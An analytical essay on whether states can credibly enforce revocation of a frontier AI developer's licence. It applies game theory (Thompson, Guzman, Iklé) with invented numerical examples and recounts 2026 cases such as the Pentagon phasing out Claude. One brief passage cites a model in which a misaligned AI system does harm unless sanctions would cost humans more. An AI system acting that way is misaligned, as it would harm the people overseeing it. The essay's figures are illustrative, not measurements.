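# The enforcer's dilemma in punishing a licensed AI developer

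## What revoking a licence asks of the states that enforce it

A licensing regime for frontier AI is an agreement among several states on safety rules for the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may sell in the member states only while it holds a licence under those rules. The heaviest penalty is revocation, after which the member states stop buying from the developer, supplying it and working with it. The threat of revocation is meant to keep developers within the rules. But the member states also use the developer's products, and would have to give them up to carry out the threat.

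In a hypothetical case, five states have licensed the same developer. Hospitals in all five use its model to write up patient records, tax offices use it to check returns, and software firms have built their own products on it. One of the five also rents data centres to the developer. The licence requires the developer to let outside evaluators test every new model before release. The developer releases one without the tests and hides the fact. Inspectors find out, the developer admits it, and nobody disputes the finding. Each of the five states must now stop the developer from operating within its borders.

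The five are the enforcing states and the developer is the violator. Its headquarters are in a sixth country, the home state, whose government backs it and may retaliate on its behalf. Follow-through means that the five impose the penalty and keep it in place.

States that enforce a revocation lose the product at once. Their hospitals and firms have to find a replacement, which may be worse or more expensive, and move their systems over before they can use it. The people affected did nothing wrong. The state that hosts the data centres also loses the developer as a tenant.

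The enforcing states may also lose trade. The home state can put tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, or hold back exports. It can also tell its other developers to stop serving the five, which would take away the obvious replacements.

The value of the home state's cooperation is harder to estimate. Its regulators are close to the developer's staff and may hear of accidents and unreleased models early, so the five states rely on them for warnings. If revocation angers the home government, it may stop passing on those warnings, leave safety talks, or cooperate less on defence or climate. Revocation also ends the five states' direct dealings with the violator, so they could know less about its next model than they did before.

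If the developer has since run the missing tests, taking its model away makes no hospital safer. The main benefit left for the enforcing states is deterring other developers. That benefit is uncertain, lies in the future and goes to all five states, whether or not each helped enforce the revocation.

### Why the plan changes after a violation

Before the violation, everyone thought the threat was right. If it worked, no developer would break the rules and nobody would have to bear the losses a penalty causes. After the violation, the threat has already failed to deter this developer, and the five states face those losses if they carry it out. Economists call it time inconsistency when a plan that was best when announced is no longer best when it is time to act.

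Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the idea in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build dams or levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build. This can happen even if the government is neither weak nor badly informed, as long as it chooses what is best at each moment and its citizens know that it will.

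A licensed developer is like the house builder. If it expects the five states to find the cut-off too damaging when the time comes, the announced penalty will not deter it. Its position also improves as it sells more, because revocation would do more harm with each hospital that depends on the model.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described a threat as a declaration that, if a certain event occurs, one will do something one would then prefer not to do. The declaration alone is therefore little evidence that the threatener will act. A threat is credible when the other side has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out.

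Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up the option of backing down, or attaching a penalty to it, before the other side chooses. An army can commit itself to fight by burning the bridge behind it, provided the enemy knows the bridge is gone. The five states might commit themselves with a law that ends the developer's access unless parliament votes to keep it. Such a law works best if the developer knows of it before deciding whether to run the tests.

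### Unwilling together, or waiting for one another

Follow-through can fail for two reasons, and the remedies differ.

The five states may not want to punish even as a group. A single government that ruled all of them, and so bore all the harm and received all the benefit, might still decide that the lesson to other developers doesn't justify the effects on hospitals, the tariffs and the lost warnings. That would be a problem of time inconsistency alone, with no conflict of interest between states.

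The group may also want to punish but fail to do so. Suppose the single government would revoke the licence because the deterrent effect is worth more than the total losses. The five states still decide separately, and each bears all the losses from its own cut-off and may anger the home state by going first, while all five benefit from the deterrence. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others. The political scientist Alexander Thompson calls this free-riding problem the sanctioners' dilemma.

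A state that is waiting for the others to act can look the same from outside as one that is unwilling to revoke, because in both cases ministers call for more study and nothing happens. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each state would do if it were certain that the other four would revoke on the same day. A state that was waiting would join them, while one that still refused does not think the penalty is worth its own share of the burden, even with the others' help.

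A designer who confuses these two problems will pick the wrong tool. A fund that compensates the hardest-hit state can get a willing group to act, but it redistributes the cost without reducing it, so it won't help a group that finds the total too high. That group needs a less costly penalty or a commitment made in advance. Even with a less costly penalty, every member may still hope that another will impose it.

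### Iklé's question

Arms control specialists were arguing about how to respond to violations long before anyone proposed to license AI developers. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the negotiators of his day worried too much about catching cheats and too little about what to do after catching them. His RAND research memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined the likelihood that detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He raised the same point in a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?"

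*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's reasons for expecting injured parties to let a violation pass. The injured state has other business with the violator, and may not want to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". World opinion gives little help because the public forgets quickly. International organisations can keep up the will to punish, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Economic and political sanctions impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and Iklé doubted that they would work without military measures behind them.

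The word "accomplished" matters most here, because the evasion is already complete and the policies it might upset are still to come. The five states are in the same position with respect to the home state.

Iklé also separated measures that restore the earlier situation from measures that punish. Restoration deters little, because a cheat who is caught ends up where he started and one who isn't caught gains. In the licensing case, an order to run the missing tests would be restorative, and a developer that expected nothing worse would risk little by skipping them. Revocation punishes and so deters more, but it also demands more of the enforcers. Iklé likewise wrote that states wishing to deter violations must show themselves ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning heavier defence spending and the risk of a sharper arms race.

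Forty years later Brad Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, asked whether this pessimism still held. Much had improved. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own inspectors or review conferences, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for serious breaches. Sanctions sometimes seemed to work. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to move North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the early 1990s. Roberts concluded that despite fundamental changes in context, the problem had changed "hardly at all". He found few cases in which outsiders had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

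Roberts gives examples of both kinds of failure. After the Gulf War the Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and for some years it backed the inspectors. Then some of the permanent members put trade in Iraqi oil ahead of disarmament. In other cases, states left enforcement to the countries in danger. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Roberts adds that governments sometimes found it more convenient to argue with Washington over the evidence than to agree to penalties. They lose that excuse when nobody disputes the violation, but imposing the penalty is just as burdensome.

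A licensed developer differs from Iraq and North Korea, which were hostile, closed states that put their weapons programmes above trade. A developer lives by selling, so it would fear exclusion from five markets more than North Korea feared sanctions. But punishing it would be harder on the enforcers, since the five states depend on the violator's model every day, whereas hardly any country depended on North Korean goods. Iraq is the closer match, because other governments wanted its oil.

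### What exists and what people have proposed

No multilateral licensing regime for frontier AI is in force. In the nearest detailed proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states found an International AI Organization. The organisation would certify jurisdictions by checking whether their regulators apply agreed minimum standards, and would leave those regulators to license developers. The model borrows from the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

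To give the certificate force, certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

The import ban and export controls would hurt the excluded country, as intended, but they would also hurt the countries that impose them. Each certified state would enforce the import ban through its own law. Its importers would have to give up some goods and trace the AI in others, and its consumers would probably pay more. The cost of export controls would be concentrated among fewer companies and states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A handful of firms and the states that host them would therefore give up sales for the sake of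 everyone else.

Certifying whole jurisdictions also makes the penalty bigger. If a home state refused to discipline its developer, the other members' remedy would be to withdraw the country's certificate, and the import ban would then cover every product built on that country's AI. Against a country with a leading AI industry, this is a far larger step than switching off one company, and that country's customers would have far more reason to avoid taking it.

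To prevent free riding, Trager and colleagues propose that, after some lead time, a state would have to write the trade bans into its own law to be certified at all. They argue that this reverses the usual collective-action problem, since states would then need to act together to avoid enforcing. The argument is good where each member is waiting for the others to act, but weaker where all of them would rather not enforce, because they can tacitly agree to leave one another's certificates in place, or never withdraw the certificate of the violator's home state to begin with.

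Later proposals rely more on restricting access to chips. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced chips. Within each country, the government could likewise deny a disobedient company the large stock of chips it needs for training. Suppliers would lose those sales, but the hospitals could keep using a model they already have, at least for a while.

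In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used in training. He says existing proposals for such agreements rely either on sanctions and referral to the Security Council or on shared keys that would let signatories shut down one another's AI infrastructure. He expects that without the keys, the great powers would face only minor material penalties for violations, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

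The United States moved towards licensing in 2026 without calling it that. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it more widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Within the month, however, the government had forced two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a de facto licensing regime, as did *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration. A White House official denied to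 CNBC that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The rules are still unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the White House had still not published its review framework by 13 October. In early December six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but these pledges too are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

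The American case shows how a home state could retaliate for a revocation. The June order against Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and the company took them offline within days of unveiling them. A home state could use the same power to cut off the enforcing states' access to its other developers. The case cannot show whether five states would stay united, because it involves one government acting on companies in its own territory.

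## How to tell whether a threat will be carried out

One way to predict whether the five states will follow through is to work out what the last party to decide would choose, then move back one decision at a time. Game theorists call this backward induction. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) sets out a game small enough to solve this way on paper.

Thompson wrote about states that break treaties, but the game fits a licensed developer with few changes. The first player is the developer. The second is the enforcer, here the five states treated as one government, which sets aside free riding among them for now. The third is a country outside the licensing regime that trades with the enforcer and has to take a public position on the penalty. The home state makes no moves in the game, but its retaliation counts as part of the harm revocation does to the enforcer.

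### The moves and what they cost

The developer moves first and either complies or violates. If it complies, the game ends. If it violates, the enforcer either revokes the licence or ignores the violation. If the enforcer revokes, the third state either supports the revocation or opposes it.

Seven costs decide what happens:

- *c* is what the developer pays to comply, such as the delay and expense of outside tests.
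- *s* is what revocation costs the developer.
- *v* is what the enforcer loses if it lets the violation stand. Thompson has in mind a poorer supply of whatever the rule protects, or anger at home that others cheat while one's own side obeys.
- *m* is the material cost of revocation to the enforcer, including the lost product and lost trade.
- *p* is the extra political cost to the enforcer if the third state opposes it.
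- *u* is what support costs the third state, whose voters or neighbours may think the penalty one-sided or unlawful.
- *z* is what opposition costs the third state in its relations with the enforcer.

The game can end in four ways:

| How it ends | Developer | Enforcer | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −*c* | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, enforcer ignores it | 0 | −*v* | minus its own loss from the violation |
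| Enforcer revokes, third state supports | −*s* | −*m* | −*u* |
| Enforcer revokes, third state opposes | −*s* | −*m* − *p* | −*z* |

Each player compares only the numbers in its own column, so nobody has to decide whether a lost contract is worse for the developer than a disrupted hospital is for the enforcer.

### Solving the game backwards

The third state decides last. It supports the revocation if support costs it less than opposition, that is, if *u* < *z*.

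When the enforcer chooses, it knows whether the third state will support or oppose revocation. It loses *v* if it ignores the violation. If it revokes, it loses *m* with the third state's support and *m* + *p* with its opposition. It therefore revokes if *v* > *m* when it expects support, and only if *v* > *m* + *p* when it expects opposition. If *v* is smaller than *m*, the third state's position makes no difference, because the enforcer would not revoke even with support.

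The developer chooses first and can foresee how the enforcer will respond. It complies if it expects revocation and *s* > *c*, but if it expects the enforcer to ignore a violation, it violates however large *s* is, because it will never incur that loss.

A threat works only if the penalty would hurt the developer more than compliance would, and the enforcer would rather impose it than let the violation go. The second condition also decides the outcome in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), where a government threatens to sanction a misaligned AI system. The system does harm only when sanctions would be worse for the humans than the harm itself.

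### A threat that would work if the developer believed it

Suppose the developer would lose *c* = 4 by complying and *s* = 12 if its license were revoked. The enforcer loses *v* = 4 from the violation and would lose *m* = 6 by revoking the license.

The threat passes the first test because a developer that was sure of losing its licence would comply, losing 4 rather than 12. It fails the second test because, after a violation, the enforcer would lose 6 by revoking the licence but only 4 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The developer foresees this and violates, losing nothing itself and leaving the enforcer with a loss of 4.

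A binding commitment to punish, made before the violation, would have left the enforcer 4 better off because the developer would have complied. After the violation, carrying out the threat leaves the enforcer 2 worse off than not carrying it out.

Doubling the penalty to 24 would not help, because the developer already fears revocation enough but doubts that the enforcer will carry it out. A harsher penalty might widen the gap between *m* and *v*, since cutting off a supplier more completely usually hurts its customers more. To make the threat credible, the enforcer would have to bring *m* below 4, raise *v* above 6, or arrange beforehand to lose more than 2 by backing down, in addition to its loss from the violation. A combination of smaller changes would also work.

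### When a third state objects

Suppose the enforcer has arranged a replacement for the developer's model, so that *m* falls to 3 while *v* stays at 4. With the third state's support, the enforcer would revoke the license, because losing 3 is better than losing 4.

Suppose the enforcer loses a further 2 if the third state opposes revocation (*p* = 2), and the third state loses 1.5 by supporting it and 0.5 by opposing it (*u* = 1.5, *z* = 0.5). The third state would oppose it. The enforcer would then lose 5 by revoking the license, which is more than 4, so it ignores the violation. Because the enforcer expects the opposition, the third state never has to state it publicly.

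Thompson's solution is a side deal in which the enforcer promises not to impose losses on the third state if it supports the revocation, and implies that it will impose them otherwise. These losses have to exceed *u* − *z*, which is 1 here. The enforcer might, for instance, threaten to remove the third state from a joint research programme worth more than 1 to it. The third state would then lose more than 1.5 by opposing the revocation, so it would support it. The enforcer would lose only *m*, which is 3, and would revoke. A developer that knew of the deal would comply, so nobody would bear the losses from a revocation.

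Thompson's condition for such a deal is *p* > *u* − *z*, which means the support must be worth more to the enforcer than what the third state gives up by providing it. The example meets this condition because 2 is greater than 1. But the deal depends on a second threat, against the third state, and the game doesn't include any harm the enforcer would suffer by carrying it out. If expelling a partner from the research programme would hurt the enforcer badly, the partner may not believe this threat either.

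The enforcer could instead pay the third state for its support. The third state would want at least 1, which would raise the cost of revocation from 3 to 4. That equals *v*, so the enforcer would gain nothing by acting. An enforcer that would revoke even against opposition can spend up to *p* on support, the amount that support saves it. One that would otherwise back down can spend only up to *v* − *m*, so the condition for acting becomes *v* − *m* > *u* − *z*. Here both sides equal 1. The enforcer can still succeed by offering something worth more to the third state than it costs the enforcer to provide. Early access to safety test results, for example, might be worth 1 to a country that has no testers of its own and cost the enforcer 0.3. The total cost would then be 3.3, and revocation would be worthwhile again.

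The enforcer could sometimes get the third state's support without giving anything in return. Suppose the third state would lose 2 if the violation stood, 1.5 if it supported a revocation, and 0.5 if it opposed one. It would rather support a revocation than have none, but once the enforcer has acted, it would do better to oppose. The enforcer foresees this and does nothing, so the third state loses 2. Both would be better off if the third state publicly promised its support before any violation, provided it would find the promise awkward to break.

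Thompson assumes that opposition leaves *s* unchanged, because research had found no straightforward link between how many states join economic sanctions and how well they work. This simplification fits licensing poorly. A developer shut out of five markets can look for new customers in the country that opposed the revocation, and its home government can offset some of the lost sales with its own contracts. If that reduced *s* from 12 to 3, the developer would accept the penalty rather than comply at a cost of 4. The threat would then fail the first test, even if the enforcer were determined to act.

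### When the harm is already done

In the table, an enforcer that revokes the license loses *m* but no longer loses *v*, on the assumption that the penalty undoes the violation. This assumption is reasonable for an illegal tariff, because the country can remove it and trade can resume. In licensing, part of the harm may be irreversible by the time the enforcer acts.

Let *k* be the share of the harm that revocation can still undo. An enforcer loses *v* if it ignores the violation, and *m* plus the irreparable harm, (1 − *k*)*v*, if it revokes. Because it bears the irreparable harm either way, it revokes only if *kv* > *m* when it has support, or *kv* > *m* + *p* when it faces opposition.

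With *v* = 4 and *m* = 3, *k* has to exceed three quarters. If revocation could undo only half the harm, the enforcer would avoid a loss of 2 but take on a loss of 3, so it would not revoke even if the side deal brought the third state onto its side.

A severe violation may be less likely to bring revocation than a modest one. If a violation causes 20 units of harm and revocation can undo a tenth of it, the enforcer saves 2 units by revoking the license. If the violation causes only 4 units but revocation can undo all of it, the enforcer saves 4.

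The worst cases in AI may be of the first kind. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates both the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The numerical weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to others. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, but a few are enough to run it. If a developer published such a model in breach of its licence, revocation would end the developer's sales in five countries but would not remove the copies already in circulation. Barnett rates a lack of deterrence and enforcement as reversible, so governments might recover the will to punish only after the harm had become permanent.

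By contrast, *k* may be close to 1 when a secret training run is discovered halfway through, because revocation takes away the data centres and chip deliveries that the developer needs to finish. In the hypothetical case of the skipped tests, *k* falls close to zero once the developer has run them and found no danger. The deterrent effect on other developers then has to justify revocation. This benefit is added to *kv* on the left-hand side, and with *m* = 6 it would have to be worth more than 6 on its own. Its size depends on what other developers conclude about the enforcing states' reputation.

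Delay can also reduce *k*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. If one secretly carries on and the other finds out in time, the injured power can restart its own programme. Restarting is credible only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe in a race. In Gan's example, the position is worth 1.2 and the cost and risk total 0.8, so the injured power restarts.

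Those figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% when both powers race. If it were 55% and nothing else changed, restarting would recover 0.9 but lose 0.95, so the injured power would do better to tolerate the cheating. A response that also endangers the responder can stop being credible after a fairly small change in the estimated danger.

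The leader must also restart before the cheat overtakes it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat who starts later catches up faster. The weaker power would need 12 months to reach the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six by month 24. A secret programme begun in month 12 would catch up after 8.6 months, so a leader that discovered it after ten months would be too late. In the example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9 if the leader can respond at once, but only until month 10.9 if it needs two months to restart.

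A licensing regime would face the same difficulty whenever the harm grows or spreads with time. Revoking a license might be worthwhile in the first month but not in the sixth, so the developer has good reason to ask for further talks.

### When the developer can only guess

The players in Thompson's game know exactly what the others stand to lose, so no one ever imposes a penalty. A credible threat deters the violation, and the enforcer ignores the violation when the threat isn't credible. Thompson attributes the sanctions that real states impose to uncertainty and miscalculation. The sanctions historians can study therefore come mostly from difficult cases in which the threat had already failed. This is a fair objection to judging enforcement by its visible record, including Roberts's short list of violators whom outsiders brought back into compliance, because states that complied for fear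 of a penalty would never appear on such a list.

A real developer has to guess at *v* and *m*. If it thinks the chance of revocation is *q*, it expects to lose *q* × *s* by violating, and it complies if that is more than *c*. With *s* = 12 and *c* = 4, it complies whenever it thinks the chance is better than one in three, so the threat does not have to be certain to deter it.

Suppose the developer knows that *v* is 4 but thinks *m* is equally likely to be 3 or 9. The average is 6, the same as in the first example, where the threat was empty. But now there is an even chance that *m* is 3, in which case the enforcer would revoke the license. Violating costs the developer 6 on average and complying costs 4, so it complies. If *m* is really 9, it has complied even though the enforcer would not have carried out the threat.

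If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that *m* is 3, it expects to lose an average of 3 by violating, and it takes the risk. If *m* is in fact 3, the enforcer revokes the license. The developer then loses 12 and the enforcer loses 3, and both would have preferred compliance.

Both sides have reason to misstate *m*, because a guess about it can decide the outcome. The developer benefits if everyone believes that hospitals cannot manage without its model, while ministers benefit if the developer believes that they can. Their statements about the cost of switching are therefore weak evidence. If the enforcing states have already paid for a replacement and tried it in some of their hospitals, that is stronger evidence that they will carry out the threat, because a government that was bluffing would have less reason to spend the money.

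Uncertainty also makes the size of the penalty matter somewhat again. If *s* rises from 12 to 24, a one-in-six chance of revocation is enough to deter the developer. But imposing a larger penalty usually hurts the enforcer more, and if doubling the penalty cuts the chance of revocation by more than half, the developer has less to fear. This is one reason to consider smaller penalties.

The enforcer may be guessing too, because it cannot know what the home state will do until that state acts. It may want to wait for better information, which is sensible if the harm can be dealt with later but can be ruinous if *k* is falling.

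### Retaliation or reputation

Thompson's article was a reply to Andrew Guzman, a law professor whose book *How International Law Works* (2008) set out to explain why selfish states often obey international law. Guzman gave three reasons. If a state breaks a rule, other states may stop keeping the rule too (reciprocity), punish the state even though doing so also hurts them (retaliation), or trust it less in future (reputation). He thought reputation explained most of the obedience.

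Reciprocity helps in only a few kinds of cases. No government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens because another government mistreats its citizens. A threat by the five states to answer a skipped safety test by dropping their own tests would be similarly hard to believe. Guzman rated retaliation low because it often harms the retaliating state too much for the threat to be believable, and because each state in a large group leaves retaliation to the others.

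Guzman's later view is similar. In *The Rarity of Rewarding* (2021), he and Raustiala write that retaliation hurts both sides and that there may be little reason to carry it out after a breach. They do see one advantage of threats over rewards, which is that a state gives up almost nothing when a threat works but has to provide a reward every time. They add that states can ignore a breach, much as business partners often overlook a broken contract and keep working together. The enforcer in Thompson's game ignores a breach when *v* is less than *m*.

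Damage to reputation does not depend on anyone deciding to carry out a threat, because it happens when other states revise their expectations. In Guzman's simple model in *Reputation and International Law* (2006), observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply even when that means giving up a fairly large amount, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only when it gives up less. They change their opinion when a state does something unexpected, so a violation that everyone expected does no further damage. Guzman accepts that strong reasons to violate can outweigh reputation, which he says affects decisions at the margin like any other influence.

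In the running example, the developer saves 4 by violating. Suppose it would also lose 3 through damaged trust, perhaps because regulators would attach stricter conditions to its next licence. It would still gain 1 by violating, so that loss alone would not deter it. But since the developer would lose 12 if its licence were revoked, a chance of revocation just over one in twelve would then be enough. Damage to reputation can make a doubtful threat sufficient, even when neither would deter the developer alone.

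It is hard to say whether 3 is realistic. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that Guzman offers no good way to measure how much a state loses when its reputation suffers, so almost any behaviour can be made to fit his theory. Brewster also thinks he overstates this loss. A government that expects to leave office in two years has little reason to protect its country's reputation for the next twenty, and other states may give its successor a fresh start. They may learn little from a breach in one field about how the country will behave in another. Excluding a violator can also undermine the effort to solve a problem that needs everyone's participation, such as climate change.

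These objections also apply to companies. A developer can replace its chief executive and promise that things will be different. And the enforcing states want the leading developers inside the licensing regime, where inspectors can watch them, so refusing to deal with one indefinitely would harm the states themselves.

Thompson agrees that reputation has limits but argues that Guzman gave up on retaliation too early. One reason is that a state can gain from punishing. A rich and powerful state may benefit enough from a rule to pay the whole cost of enforcing it. If it lets one violation pass, others may follow and bring down an agreement that took years to negotiate. Punishing may also earn it a reputation for both toughness and defending the law. Groups at home may want the rule enforced too. In licensing, an obvious example would be rival developers who had paid for their own tests.

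Thompson also expects institutions to reduce the political cost *p*. An international body can clarify what the rules mean and establish who has broken them. It can also help show the enforcer's motives. Taking a case to such a body brings delay, conditions and public scrutiny, so a state that accepts these seems less likely to be pursuing private aims.

When nobody disputes the violation, the first two services have already served their purpose. A third state may still suspect that the five want to clear the market for their own AI companies, and a decision by the licensing body would help to reduce that suspicion. The decision would lower *p*, but *p* matters only if *v* is greater than *m*. Thompson makes the same point, and the game supports Guzman here, since the enforcer does not retaliate when *v* = 4 and *m* = 6.

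The benefits on Thompson's list would have to add more than 2 to *v* to reverse that result, unless the enforcer can also reduce *m*. Thompson gives good reasons to think these benefits exist but does not measure them. He expects material costs to be insignificant when the enforcer is much more powerful than the violator. Five states whose hospitals run on the developer's model, and whose exporters depend on its home state, do not have that advantage.

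## Estimating and reducing what the enforcing states would lose

In the running example, the enforcer ignores the violation because it would lose more from revocation (*m* = 6) than from the violation (*v* = 4). No real government knows its *m* that precisely. To estimate it, officials should start by listing what people use the model for. They should do this before any violation, because afterwards every ministry that dreads switching away from the model has a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be.

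### How to estimate the loss

The five states can build up the estimate in steps:

1. List the uses of the developer's models in public services, critical industries and large firms, including uses inside products that other companies sell.
2. For each use, estimate how many months a replacement would take. Buying it may be quick. Security checks, moving the data, adapting the software around the model and retraining staff usually take longer.
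3. Estimate what users would lose in the meantime. Doctors who go back to typing their own notes see fewer patients, but they still see patients.
4. Add the trade at risk, multiplied by the chance that the home state would tax it or hold it back.
5. Add the cooperation at risk in the same way.

The loss for a single use is its monthly value, times the share of that value users lose while waiting for a working replacement, times the number of months they wait, plus the one-off expense of switching. If the replacement is permanently worse, the loss also includes the remaining shortfall.

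An *m* of 6 might break down as follows for the five states together. The figures are invented and use the same units as before.

| Item | How the loss arises | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | worth 0.5 a month, 40% lost for 10 months, plus 0.3 to switch | 2.3 |
| Tax checks | worth 0.2 a month, 50% lost for 6 months, plus 0.1 to switch | 0.7 |
| Software firms' products | worth 0.4 a month, 25% lost for 6 months, plus 0.2 to switch | 0.8 |
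| Data-centre rent | worth 0.05 a month, all lost for 4 months | 0.2 |
| Trade with the home state | 30% chance of losing 4 | 1.2 |
| Cooperation with the home state | 40% chance of losing 2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 6.0 |

The model and the rent account for 4 of the 6, so the enforcer would gain nothing by revoking the licence even if the home state did not react. More than half of that 4 comes from the hospitals, mainly from their wait for a good replacement, which adds 0.2 a month. Shortening the wait from ten months to two would reduce the loss by 1.6, whereas making the switch itself free would reduce it by only 0.3.

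The trade and cooperation rows are the least reliable. If the chance of losing the trade is 60% instead of 30%, *m* rises to 7.2. Losses in different rows can also rise together, because retaliation that kept the home state's other developers away would also delay replacements. Officials should calculate low and high estimates of *m* and check whether *v* falls between them. If *v* is well above or well below both, they can stop refining the estimate.

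Enforcing states can use two cases from 2026 to estimate some of what they would lose. The US government forced a leading developer's models out of use twice that year, once over about seven months and once overnight.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were the only AI models running on the US Department of Defense's classified systems. The military used them mainly to sift intelligence reports, including during the war on Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in summer 2025.

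The US Department of Defense wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It held that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a human's approval and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. The department answered that the law already forbade what worried the company, and that the armed forces and the law, not a supplier, should decide how to use the model. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account that draws on BBC reporting, describes both positions.

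By mid-February, one official had conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month limit for dropping its products. Anthropic had not given way, either because it did not believe the threat or because it valued its two exceptions more than the business it stood to lose.

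On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, followed with the detailed order. It told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work within the same period. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work for which "no viable alternative exists". Units seeking one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that exempted uses could continue past the 180-day deadline.

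Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. But on 2 April Davies signed a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September, to leave time for paperwork before the department's deadline.

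Even the reporting was difficult, because software companies subcontract to one another and build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it relies on sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense called the inventory alone a complex process. The five states would have the same trouble listing their uses, but they could save much of the time this takes by requiring suppliers to declare, when they sign a contract, which models their products depend on.

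Some users moved away from Claude quickly. Capital Brief reported in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quoted a colonel who said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps the military analyse intelligence and find targets.

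The units fighting in Iran could not move so fast. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition there (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

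Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude in Maven. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But 吳 relates that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. 吳's account refers to the military's main intelligence and data systems without naming Maven, so both versions could be true if Claude stayed in use longer in other systems. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A former defence official told the BBC that removing such deeply embedded tools was painful.

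Michael was defending the ban and Sankar sells software that lets customers switch between models, so both had reason to make the change sound easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so their motives are harder to judge. Dates are better evidence of *m* than descriptions of how smoothly the change went, and they suggest it was slow. The department had planned on six months and took at least seven.

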